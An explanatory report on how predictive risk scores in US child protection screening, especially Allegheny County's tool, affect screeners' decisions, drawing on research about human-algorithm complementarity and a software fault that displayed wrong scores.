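# When risk scores help human screeners: uncertain and hurried decisions in child protection and social services

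## How a risk score enters the decision to investigate a family

Child protection agencies in the United States receive reports, called referrals, that someone may be abusing or neglecting a child. In a step called screening, workers either "screen in" a referral, which means that someone will investigate, or "screen out" the referral, which usually means that nobody will. Since 2016, several counties have given screening workers a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses past administrative records to estimate the chance of a later event, usually a child's removal from home. Workers see the model's output as a risk score, which in most of these counties is a number from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest).

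Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which contains Pittsburgh, began using a risk score to help decide which families to investigate in August 2016. In a 2024 review of research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services listed Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties (Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas) among the places using similar aids. Nearly all the field evidence on risk scores in social services comes from child protection. Researchers in that field want to know which decisions a score improves, whether it helps most when the worker is unsure or short of time, and whether workers with a score do better than either the workers or the model would alone.

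Agencies received about 4.365 million referrals in the 2024 federal fiscal year and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017, according to *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), Child Welfare Monitor's commentary on the government's annual statistics.

### From the hotline to the front door

Suppose a teacher calls the hotline because a seven-year-old has come to school hungry all week and says nobody was home last night. State law requires teachers to report such suspicions. Professionals made 70.9% of the reports that agencies screened in during 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* (2025). A hotline worker writes down the allegation and the names of the people in the household.

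In Pennsylvania, county staff must investigate any allegation of abuse or severe neglect, and must begin within 24 hours. Such allegations made up 17% of Allegheny's reports in 2015, according to the developers' account in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). The teacher's call would probably be among the rest, where county staff decide whether to investigate.

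Counties differ in who decides whether to investigate a referral. In Allegheny, a call screener and a supervisor decide jointly, and the county makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. Other counties use teams. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large western county where a facilitator and up to three caseworkers meet for one hour to review up to four referrals, which leaves about fifteen minutes for each when the list is full. The team members have other jobs and screen only several times a month. On busy days, the lead supervisor decides any leftover referrals alone. In the Colorado county studied in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026), a team of about five hears the allegation read aloud, one member looks up records while another types notes, and the team talks until everyone agrees. That county screens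 in about 30% of its referrals.

Workers can look up earlier referrals and their outcomes, criminal records, and custody disputes. Allegheny's staff can also search records of mental health, drug treatment and homeless services. But workers struggle to find the time, because one referral may name two parents, several siblings, an alleged perpetrator and other adults at the address, and each may have a file. Allegheny's developers also worried about consistency, since workers might give a father's criminal record heavy weight in one decision and overlook it in the next.

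If the team screens in the teacher's call, it also sets a deadline for the first visit, three or five days in Haim and Vaithianathan's county. Across states, the average time from referral to first contact was 102 hours in 2023. An investigator meets the child and the family, and has up to 60 days to decide whether the evidence supports the allegation. The investigator can offer services or, in extreme cases, start the process of removing the child. Roughly 3.1 million children received an investigation or a lighter "alternative response" in 2023, and about 145,000 of them entered foster care around the same time. If the team screens the call out, the family often never learns that anyone reported them.

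Both errors can do harm. A wrong screen-out can leave a child in danger. States reported 1,773 deaths from maltreatment in 2024, according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America. Allegheny's developers found 21 children who died or suffered critical injury from maltreatment more than 50 days after a referral; workers had screened out 10 of them. A wrong screen-in brings an investigator to a family that did not need one. The investigation is burdensome and often stigmatizing, and a formal finding can put a parent on a state registry that bars the parent from certain jobs. This harm is smaller in each case but can reach far more people, because about 37% of American children go through an investigation before adulthood. Haim and Vaithianathan expect agencies to lean towards investigating too much, because the news covers missed cases but not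 needless visits.

### How developers build the model

Developers start with old referrals whose outcomes they know. For the second version of Allegheny's tool, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (*Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, 2019) took 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child on each referral. They kept the 45,801 in which workers had screened the child in. They added 451 variables to each record about the child, the family and the alleged perpetrator, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioral health and birth records. Then they labeled each record with the outcome the model would predict, which was whether the child entered court-ordered care outside the home within two years. They fitted the model on 70% of the records and kept the rest for testing.

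The method there, and in the two counties just described, is a form of logistic regression known as LASSO. The estimated probability of removal is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ)),

where the x's are the facts on file and the b's are weights. Ordinary logistic regression picks the weights that best fit the old records. LASSO adds a penalty proportional to |b₁| + … + |bₖ|, which drives the weights of unhelpful variables to exactly zero. In Allegheny 126 variables survived. In the two team-based counties most of the predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection.

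In the last step, developers rank the probabilities and divide the ranking into twenty equal groups, scored 1 to 20, so that a 20 marks the top 5% of child records. The score is therefore a rank, though it is easy to misread as a probability. In Grimon and Mills's county, the estimated chance of removal within two years is under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. By this estimate, more than half of the children who score 20 would stay at home during those two years. The chance of removal also rises more than twice as much between 15 and 20 as it does between 1 and 15. The percentages appear in a corner of the workers' screen, but Grimon and Mills found that the teams seem to have discussed only the 1 to 20 score.

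A referral usually names more than one child, and workers notice the highest score in the household. *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union's audit of the Allegheny tool, gives the example of siblings aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The family counts as an 18 even if the alleged victim is the five-year-old. Workers therefore see high scores more often than the scale suggests. The scale is designed so that 15% of child records score 18 or above, but 24% of Allegheny referrals had a maximum score in that range and included a child aged 16 or under.

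Developers report accuracy as the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Allegheny model and the models in both team-based counties all have an AUC of about 0.76, so they put roughly one such pair in four in the wrong order. An agency cannot tell from the AUC where to set its threshold, or how many mistakes it would make near that threshold. A reported AUC can also be too high. Allegheny's developers first reported 77% to 78% for version one, then conceded that this was too high because some sibling groups were split between the training and test records.

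### What the score leaves out

Most of these tools calculate the score from the family's history without using the current allegation, so a report of a hungry child and an empty house would not change it. Haim and Vaithianathan describe this as a design choice. Grimon and Mills also give a practical reason: the text of a new referral never reaches the state servers where the model runs. Allegheny's tool is the exception. Its second version includes the type of allegation, partly because the developers thought that leaving it out of the first version might have made the score less believable to screeners.

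It can be reasonable to leave the current allegation out of the score, because screeners already concentrate on the crisis that prompted the call. Allegheny's developers wanted the score to supply a longer-term view. But a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may then score near the bottom, even though state law in the county Grimon and Mills studied requires an investigation. The score may also be near the top for a child with an extensive record when the call describes nothing that legally counts as maltreatment. Managers in that county trained workers on both examples before introducing the tool. In Grimon and Mills's trial, 29% of the children had no family history with child protection, so the model had little information about them.

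The score also does not estimate what an investigation would achieve. A family at high risk may already have all the help the agency can offer, while a family at moderate risk might gain a lot from one visit. Grimon and Mills distinguish the level of risk, which the model predicts, from the benefit of further investigation, which workers have to judge.

Older tools have different gaps. Around two thirds of states use some version of Structured Decision Making, a checklist of fixed questions. A worker adds or subtracts points for each answer to reach a risk level. The checklist must be short because busy workers fill it in, and their own impressions affect the answers. States usually use the same point values without checking them locally. A predictive model takes hundreds of fields directly from stored records, and its weights are fitted to local or statewide data.

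Allegheny's 2024 review cites a California comparison of a predictive model with the checklist. Of the 7% of children whom the model ranked highest, 74.9% went into foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group that the checklist ranked highest. The model was patterned on Allegheny's, so it should be expected to do better on foster care. The gap in confirmed abuse, 33.0% compared with 12.8%, is more persuasive, though child protection staff make those findings too.

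### The trouble with removal as a target

A child's removal is evidence of danger, but it also depends on which families officials were watching and how readily the agency and court acted. If workers have investigated poor families more eagerly for years, they will have found more grounds for removal among them, and a model fitted to those records will give similar families higher scores. The ACLU's auditors add that this process can reinforce itself, because scores influence which families workers investigate, investigations lead to removals, and developers then judge the scores' accuracy by those removals.

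In Allegheny's records, 13% of children whom workers had screened in went into foster care within two years, against 5% of those screened out. Workers were presumably picking out the riskier families, but someone who visits a home is also more likely to find a reason to remove a child than someone who never goes. It is hard to tell how much of the difference each explains. Official findings of maltreatment also vary with policy. In 2024 New Jersey confirmed 1.2 victims per 1,000 children and Maine 15.4, and according to Child Welfare Monitor, actual maltreatment is unlikely to differ by nearly that much.

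The developers, Vaithianathan and colleagues, acknowledge "valid concerns" that such a model predicts the system's response instead of the underlying risk. Part of their defence is that the alternatives were worse. Deaths and critical injuries were too rare to model, and official findings meant little for the less severe referrals that make up most of the county's caseload. The first version also included a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again. They dropped it because it gave high scores to families in custody disputes and because racial disparity is greatest at the point of new reports.

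The developers' main reply uses hospital records, which child protection workers do not write. They linked the referrals to data from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The odds of a hospital visit for any injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals, and the odds of a visit for an injury suggesting abuse were 1.46 times as high. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate* reports a larger difference from the published study, which compared high-risk children with low-risk ones and found 2.0 abuse-related injuries per 1,000 against 0.2. The developers also checked whether the score predicted cancer, which a measure of maltreatment risk should not do. For all children together, the odds ratio was 1.23, but this estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no link.

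This is decent evidence that the score tracks real harm, but the results are more mixed than the developers' summary suggests. The cancer check failed for non-Black children (odds ratio 1.68, 95% interval 1.16 to 2.43), so the score may partly reflect poor health or heavy hospital use. The link with abusive injury was weaker for Black children, at 1.23 against 1.60 for other children. Grimon and Mills, who had hospital records from the whole of Colorado, also found that children with higher scores went on to suffer more harm. The score therefore reflects more than agency habits, but how much of it is habit remains unclear and may differ between groups of families.

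### Better than the worker, or better than both

Two quite different claims can hide behind the statement that a score "helps". Let loss stand for the average cost of mistakes, and let "team" mean the workers together with the score. There is an assistance gain when

loss(team) < loss(human).

There is complementarity when

loss(team) < min(loss(human), loss(model)).

In a hypothetical example, workers alone decide wrongly in 30% of referrals and the model alone in 27%. If workers with the score are wrong in 28%, the score has helped them, but the model alone would have done better, so there is only an assistance gain. If they are wrong in 25%, they do better than either workers or the model alone, which is complementarity.

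The team can only beat both if the worker and the model are good at different things. The same invented rates could arise like this, with the two kinds of family equally common:

| | Workers alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Families with long records | 40% | 20% |
| Families with short records | 20% | 34% |
| All referrals | 30% | 27% |

A team that tossed a coin to decide whether to follow the worker or the model would be wrong in 28.5% of referrals. If it followed the better of the two in seven referrals out of ten, it would be wrong in about 25%, and if it always did so, in 20%. The improvement depends on knowing when to follow the worker and when to follow the model. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022), a theoretical paper on combined predictions, proves that in the setting it analyses, complementarity is impossible if either party has the lower loss on every kind of case, or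 if the weight on each party's judgment is the same in every case.

A plain error rate also counts a missed child and a needless visit as equally bad. An agency that considered a missed child ten times worse would give that error ten times the weight, which could change how the worker, the model and the team rank.

No county can simply look these numbers up, because the decision changes what happens next and the records show only what followed the decision the team made. Say the team screens in the teacher's call, the investigator arranges help with food and childcare, and two years pass without another report. The visit may have prevented harm, or there may have been no harm to prevent. If the team had screened the call out, two years without another report could mean that the child was safe or that nobody reported the harm. Allegheny's developers compare their position with that of researchers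 who predict hospital readmissions, who can study patients who received no care after discharge. Child protection has no such group, because the agency has already intervened in about half of the cases.

A randomized trial avoids part of this problem. If a county shows the score for some families and withholds it for others at random, researchers can compare later harm in the two groups without judging which individual decisions were right. That comparison measures the assistance gain. Measuring complementarity requires a third group, in which the county investigates the referrals with the highest scores and uses no human judgment. State law usually prevents this, because it requires an investigation of certain allegations whatever the score. Grimon and Mills call such a group "legally and practically infeasible" in their county, and had to estimate what the model would have done alone. Any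 field claim of complementarity therefore depends on assumptions about hypothetical decisions.

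## Which decisions a score can change

By the time screening workers see a risk score, they have usually formed some view of the referral. The score changes the decision only if it outweighs that view. How often this happens depends on how sure the worker is, how strongly the score points the other way, and how much it adds to what the worker has already read. A simple arithmetic model combines these three factors. This report calls it the weighting model to distinguish it from the predictive risk model that produces the score.

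### Two estimates and a line

In a simple model, each family's need for an investigation is a number on a scale, and the family needs a visit only if that number is above zero. Nobody can observe the true need. The worker estimates it as w, and the score, converted to the same scale, gives a second estimate, s. The standard deviations of their errors, σw and σs, measure how far off the worker and the score typically are.

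A careful decision-maker weights each estimate by its precision, which is 1/σ². If the two sets of errors are independent, the combined estimate is

(1 − k)w + ks, where k = σw² / (σw² + σs²).

Most counties' scores leave out the current allegation, so suppose the score is less precise than the worker's estimate, with σw = 1 and σs = 2. Then k = 1/5 = 0.2. A worker starts at +0.2, leaning slightly towards investigating, and sees a score of −2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−2) = −0.24, so the worker screens the family out. A colleague who starts at +1.5 and sees the same score moves only to +0.8 and still screens the family in.

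In a hurried decision, the worker doesn't have time to read all the available records. Suppose this raises σw to 2. The weight on the score becomes 4/8 = 0.5, and the worker at +1.5 now moves to 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The decision changes even though the first impression and the score are the same as before.

In general, a score on the other side of the line from the worker's estimate reverses the decision only if it is more than (1 − k)/k times as far from the line as the estimate is. That is four times as far for the unhurried worker and just over the same distance for the hurried one. A score exactly at the line never reverses the decision, because it moves the estimate towards the line but not across it.

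### When both have read the same file

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If a bitter ex-partner has made three false reports about a mother, those reports may raise both the score and the worker's estimate. Let ρ be the correlation between the two sets of errors. The best weight on the score becomes

k = (σw² − ρσwσs) / (σw² + σs² − 2ρσwσs).

At ρ = 0.5, the weight on the score is (1 − 1)/(1 + 4 − 2) = 0 for the unhurried worker, who should therefore ignore it, and (4 − 2)/(4 + 4 − 4) = 0.5 for the hurried one.

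*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a closely related model that gives the correlation a concrete meaning. Person and machine each average some of the clues in a common pool, and an overlap coefficient measures the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. In the notation used above, this overlap is ρσs/σw. It is 1 for the unhurried worker, who has already read everything behind the score, and 0.5 for the hurried worker, who has read half of it.

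The table shows how much the score helps in each situation. The score alone has a mean squared error of 4 in every situation. The last two columns give the chance, before the worker sees the score, that it will reverse the decision, assuming the worker had no expectation about the family before forming the estimate.

| | Squared error, worker alone | Squared error, worker with score | Reversal at +0.2 | Reversal at +1.5 |
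|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, independent errors | 1 | 0.8 | 33% | under 0.1% |
| Hurried, independent errors | 4 | 2 | 44% | 14% |
| Unhurried, ρ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Hurried, ρ = 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 42% | 7% |

Four predictions follow, which field studies can test:

- The score should change decisions mostly in borderline cases, where the worker's own judgment lies close to the line.
- Its effect should grow when workers are hurried.
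- It should have no effect when the score itself lies at the line, which is roughly where mid-range scores are.
- Workers with the score should do better than the score alone only if they know something the predictive model does not. If the model already used everything the worker knew, the best weight on the score would be 1, and the worker could only match it.

### A borderline case is not a mid-range score

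A case is borderline when workers are unsure what to decide, whatever its risk score. For example, a team might be torn over the teacher's call and then see a score of 19, which has a good chance of settling the decision. A mid-range score can also accompany a clear decision. If a caller describes sexual abuse, the team will investigate even if the score is 10. So a study that sorts referrals by score and finds no effect among mid-range scores has not shown that scores fail to help unsure workers.

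The neutral score, which favors neither screening in nor screening out, may also differ from the middle of the scale. Teams in Grimon and Mills's county screen in about 30% of referrals, and the top 30% of child records start at a score of 15, so a 10 there is mild evidence for screening out. In the records behind Allegheny's second model, workers had screened in 56% of children, which puts the neutral score near 9 or 10. These figures are rough, partly because workers notice the highest score in a household.

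Even a score at the line can matter when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) study a yes-or-no choice to act when the probability of exceeding a threshold is high enough, and point out that new information can raise the average estimate yet lower that probability. Suppose serious danger begins at +1, and an agency visits any family with at least a 25% chance of being in serious danger. A worker puts a family at 0 with an error spread of 2, so the chance is 31%. A precise score then raises the estimate to 0.1 but cuts the spread to 1. The chance falls to 18%, and the agency screens the family out. The worker now thinks the family is slightly needier than before, but is more confident that it is not in serious danger.

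### What the worker knows and the model does not

The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "broken leg" for private information that overrides a formula's prediction. A formula may predict correctly, week after week, that a man will go to the cinema, but a friend who knows that he broke his leg this morning will make a better prediction. In screening, the current allegation is often this kind of information.

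Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a worker using a score does better than either alone, without assuming any particular distribution of errors. The conditions are simple if the team always follows a judgment that worker and score share. To beat the score alone, workers must reject wrong scores more often than right ones. To beat the unaided worker, those who change their minds because of the score must correct more errors than they introduce. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found a "dominance trap", in which people intervened less to correct an algorithm that was much stronger than they were. This could prevent the team from doing better than the algorithm alone.

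In the weighting model, combining the worker's estimate with the score can beat either alone, even if the weight on each is the same in every case. The hurried worker and the score each have a squared error of 4, but a plain average of their estimates has a squared error of 2, because a worker's overestimate can cancel an underestimate in the score. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* proves that such complementarity is impossible with fixed weights, but, as Amin and colleagues note in their review of earlier work, its theorem concerns a weighted average of the two parties' losses, which can never be below the smaller loss. Errors can cancel only if the estimates are on a scale. If the worker thinks only "investigate" and reads the score only as "do not", there is nothing to average, and the worker has to know which to follow.

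Workers also rarely know how accurate the score is, which the weighting model takes for granted. Byun and Wilder ask when someone could still use it with a guarantee of doing better on average. Let δ be the smallest covariance between score and true need that the worker is willing to assume, and γ the largest plausible covariance between the two sets of errors. A safe rule exists exactly when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the worker's estimates that is error).

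If the errors are independent or negatively correlated, any positive δ is enough. If they are positively correlated, using the score safely requires either more confidence in the score or a worker whose judgment is less reliable. For a given γ, a hurried worker can therefore safely use a score that an unhurried worker should not. Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of large language models and found positively correlated errors, which is the harder case.

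### Workers who weight badly

People do not weight information by its precision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, improved the radiologists' average performance, but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The predictions helped when radiologists were unsure, as the weighting model would suggest, but worsened their performance when they were confident, which careful weighting should never do. The predictions also worsened performance when the AI was uncertain, so the medical counterpart of a mid-range score was more harmful than the weighting model implies.

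Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. Giving a score too little weight is fairly harmless. If the unhurried worker whose errors are independent of the score's gives it a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.2, the squared error is 0.85 instead of 0.8, which is still lower than the 1 she would get without the score.

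Ignoring shared evidence is a more serious mistake. With ρ = 0.5, the unhurried worker should give the score no weight. A worker who assumes independence gives it a weight of 0.2, which raises the squared error from 1 to 1.12. The worker whose own estimate is +0.2 and who sees a score of −2 now screens out the family, although the score should not have changed the decision. The same mistake does not affect the hurried worker, because the correct weight is 0.5 either way. So a score could worsen decisions by workers who have time to read the file while improving decisions by those who don't.

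Amin and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the person already has less than half of the machine's clues, the machine's estimate helps even someone who counts the shared clues twice. With more overlap, a weak machine makes that person less accurate. A stronger machine helps, but beyond some further point it is more accurate alone than the person using it. The range in which the two together are more accurate than either alone can be narrow. For example, if the person's own evidence and prior expectation each have a precision of 1 and the overlap is two thirds, the machine's precision must be between about 0.67 and 1.11. With the same evidence and prior, no such range exists when the overlap is above 0.75.

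People may also give an algorithm's advice the same weight in every case. The similarly titled *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to give its forecast the same weight whether or not they had valuable information of their own, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Telling participants which facts the algorithm used cut the error by 25%. Steering them to use their private information only to adjust the algorithm's forecast, instead of averaging that forecast with their own, cut the error by 34%.

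*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to ask people for an adjustment to the algorithm's prediction instead of a complete forecast. People make random errors when they process facts that the algorithm already has, and a complete forecast includes those errors. The advantage of asking only for an adjustment grows with the size of the errors. A screening worker would say how far a new allegation should move the family's score, without judging the whole history again. This should help most when the worker has had to skim the file.

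Another response to bad weighting is to stop combining judgments. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the information properly, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Computer scientists call training such a sorting rule "learning to defer". *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) trains an image classifier and a rule for passing images to an expert together. In one test, the simulated expert was good at some categories of image and guessed at the rest. Over most levels of expertise, the method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a rule based on confidence scores. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, extend the idea to choosing which information the expert receives.

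A child protection agency usually cannot hand decisions to the risk model, but it could choose when to show the score. People may also respond more to an algorithm's advice when they see it less often, as participants did in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022). Based on the weighting model, the agency might show the score in borderline cases and to hurried workers. But the software has no record of how unsure a worker is, so the agency would have to ask.

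### A score may redirect attention

In the weighting model, the score is a second opinion, but it may instead change what workers look at. Grimon and Mills suspect that this happened in their trial. In their own formal model, the tool reduces the noise in the worker's judgment.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, model a person for whom attention takes effort and who receives accurate but incomplete information from a machine without effort. The machine always improves overall accuracy, though it can increase one type of error, such as false positives. It can also lead the person to put in more effort when they are most constrained, for instance by time pressure, contrary to the common worry that hurried workers will stop thinking once they have a score. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers an algorithm that gives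 no estimate and only highlights selected facts. The best selection depends on whether people take the facts at face value or also consider why the algorithm selected them.

Suppose the score saves a hurried worker from piecing together the family's history, and the worker spends that time on the allegation, which lowers σw from 2 to 1. A worker who started at +1.5 would then end up below the line about 19% of the time, even if the score carried no weight in the final judgment. Researchers can distinguish this effect of redirected attention from the effect of using the score as a second opinion. A second opinion should move decisions towards the score and have no effect when the score is at the line. Redirected attention can change decisions at any score and can move them away from the score.

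### High risk and high benefit

The weighting model also uses the score as an estimate of how much a family needs an investigation, but the predictive model estimates the chance of removal. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) uses child protection screening to show how scores can mislead when the records reflect past decisions but a worker wants to know what will happen if nobody investigates.

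In an invented example with two kinds of family, 40% of children in the first kind come to harm without a visit and 10% with one. In the second kind, 20% come to harm either way. If workers used to visit 90% of the first kind, 13% of the children in those families came to harm, compared with 20% in the second kind. A model fitted to records of these outcomes would rank the second kind higher, although the first kind is in more danger without a visit and is the only kind that a visit helps. Giving the score slightly less weight for all families would not fix this, because the score consistently understates the first kind's risk without a visit.

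Coston and colleagues propose estimating the risk a child would face if nobody investigated, by training a model on screened-out referrals and correcting for how these differ from the rest. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the screener's decision and the child's later outcome. Coston and colleagues consider that plausible in child protection but accept that nobody can test it.

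The benefit of a visit is the difference between the outcomes with and without it, so even a perfect estimate of the risk without a visit would not measure that benefit. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) examined how benefit varied with risk in five randomized trials: grants to very poor households in India, a US job training program, small school classes in Tennessee, and treatments for headaches and for sore throats after surgery. In most, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but the estimates were very uncertain, and the job training trial showed no visible trend. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes a similar result from unemployment insurance, where the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much an intervention helped.

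This does not mean that agencies should replace risk scores with benefit scores. When Sharma and Wilder predicted benefit from facts available beforehand, as an agency would have to, targeting by predicted benefit clearly beat targeting by risk only in the Tennessee trial. It did better in every trial when the ranking used outcomes that no agency could know in advance. There is also a case for helping the worst-off first, even if they gain less. Coston and colleagues note that child protection agencies have a duty to respond wherever a child may be in danger.

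The distinction affects how researchers should judge an override. A worker who screens out a family with a score of 19 may agree that the risk is as high as the score indicates and still be right that another investigation would achieve nothing. If the child later enters foster care, a study that checks decisions against removals will count the override as a mistake.

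## Default rules and wrong scores in Allegheny County

Two events in the history of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool help show how much screeners rely on a score. The county attached default rules to extreme scores, so the software fills in a decision that stands unless someone changes it. Until February 2019, a software fault also caused the tool to display some wrong scores without screeners knowing.

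### What the screener sees

The tool covers only the referrals that the county is free to dismiss. Pennsylvania calls these "general protective services" referrals, and they include reports of neglect, truancy and drug use by parents. They made up 79% of referrals in 2017, according to *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), an independent evaluation that the county commissioned from Stanford University. The law requires staff to investigate all other referrals.

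Screeners take the call, check the names against the county's databases, look up the family's records and enter the details before the software calculates the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) gives an average time of 25 to 35 minutes from the call to the finished report. Screeners have therefore usually formed an estimate before they see the score, as the weighting model assumes, and have had time to open at least some of the files.

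The screener then recommends screening out, screening in, or a "field screen", which is a home visit to find out whether the family needs a full investigation. A supervisor makes the final decision. Before 2016, screeners mainly gathered information for supervisors. The county gave them a greater role in recommendations when it introduced the tool. The investigator who later visits the family never sees the score, so researchers can use the investigator's findings as a partly independent check on the screening decision.

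### Two default rules

The first version ran two models, one for the chance of removal and one for the chance of another referral. Screeners saw the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral. The default rule used only the removal model. If any child scored 18 or more on it, the software marked the referral as a "mandatory screen-in". The name was misleading, because workers could still screen the family out with a supervisor's approval.

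In December 2018 the county introduced a second version of the tool, with new data sources and a new display. This version dropped the model that predicted another referral and predicted only removal. The county's published figures from July 2019 onwards come from a third version, which also predicts only removal.

Allegheny County now has two default rules, according to the 2024 review by its Department of Human Services. Under the "high-risk protocol", the software sets the default decision to "screen in" when the score is 18 to 20 and the household includes a child under 16. The screener sees an alert instead of the score. Under the "low-risk protocol", the software sets the default to "screen out" when the score is 1 to 12 and every child is at least seven. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do so.

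If the hungry seven-year-old in the teacher's call has no siblings and the score is 12, the software presets a screen-out. If the child has a four-year-old brother, the same score triggers no rule, and the workers have to choose for themselves.

Workers did not treat the high-risk rule as binding. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they screened in 61% of referrals in the mandatory range, 47% of those the county classed as high risk but not mandatory, 42% of medium-risk referrals and 31% of low-risk ones, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Low-risk referrals were still about half as likely to be investigated as those in the mandatory range.

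The tool was still in use in 2026. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services now describes the score on its website as an estimate of the chance that a child will experience harm within two years. That description is loose, because the model predicts court-ordered removal. Rittenhouse (2026) reports that the tool narrowed racial gaps in screening and removal.

### A fault that erased parts of the record

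When a screener requested a score, the software queried the county's databases for facts such as the number of earlier referrals. Because of the fault, some queries returned zero when the true number was higher, so the model could score a mother with five earlier referrals as if she had none. The screener could open the same databases and would still find all five.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. For each referral, they had the score workers saw at the time and the score the model gives with corrected inputs. They studied 11,802 referrals from August 2016 to December 2017, after excluding those the law required the county to investigate, those about families already under investigation, and the 7.5% for which the tool had displayed no score.

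The test compared families with the same displayed score. If workers follow the score blindly, they should screen in the same share of these families whether the score is too low, correct or too high.

Across the whole scale, decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The investigators, who did not know the scores, accepted for services more than half of the families in that range whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Workers also screened in around 30% of the families with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose correct scores were that low.

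When families should have triggered the mandatory rule, workers screened them in at about the same rate whatever score the tool displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Workers adjusted less when the score was too high. Families with overestimated scores were about as likely to be investigated as families for whom the same displayed score was correct, except at the very top of the scale. There, workers screened in 66% of all families the tool marked as mandatory and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

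That last difference, between 57% and 66%, could easily be chance. In a later paper with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova count only 41 referrals with a mistaken mandatory flag, and a rate of 57% among 41 referrals has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

The displayed score was also usually correct or close to correct. Fogliato and colleagues report that only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. By Cheng and Chouldechova's averages, the typical displayed score was about one point too low. The natural experiment therefore shows mainly how workers coped with slightly wrong scores, since only a small minority of families had scores that could have seriously misled someone.

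### Did workers catch the errors?

De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers could spot many cases where the score was wrong and override it. But a worker who had never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern.

Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 13. The first family's score is correct, but the second's should be 18 because the software has missed several earlier referrals and a jail record. A screener who reads both files will be more worried about the second family and more likely to screen it in, even without suspecting that the score is wrong. In the weighting model, this happens if the weight on the score is 0.2, and even more clearly if the weight is zero. The comparison rules out blind obedience to the score, but it can't show whether workers noticed errors or how much weight they gave the score.

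A better test would compare families who have the same correct score and are otherwise alike. If workers give the score any weight, they should investigate fewer of the families whose displayed score is lower. Fogliato and colleagues came close to this test with a regression on 23,626 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction, adjusting for the correct score, the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. Contrary to that prediction, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high for families with an underestimated score as for correctly scored families.

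A lower score can hardly have made workers more eager to investigate, so the underestimated families must have differed in some other way. Fogliato and colleagues found that they could partly predict the errors from the families' characteristics, so the errors were not random. Once screened in, the underestimated families were also considerably more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. They seem to have been in more trouble than even their correct scores indicated. This reflects well on the workers' decisions, but it also means that researchers cannot use the errors to isolate the effect of seeing a wrong score.

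Cheng and Chouldechova's analysis supports the same conclusion. Among families with the same displayed score, those whose score was an underestimate were 27 percentage points more likely to be investigated. Adjusting for the allegations, the people involved, the month and the supervisor reduced the gap to 12 points. More than half of the apparent error correction was therefore related to these factors.

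If workers investigated the highest-risk families at the same rate whether the score was right or 12 points too low, the right score may have added little to those decisions. Wrong scores do less harm when workers rely on them less. The finding is good evidence that workers with access to the files can protect families from a faulty score, but weaker evidence that they need a correct one.

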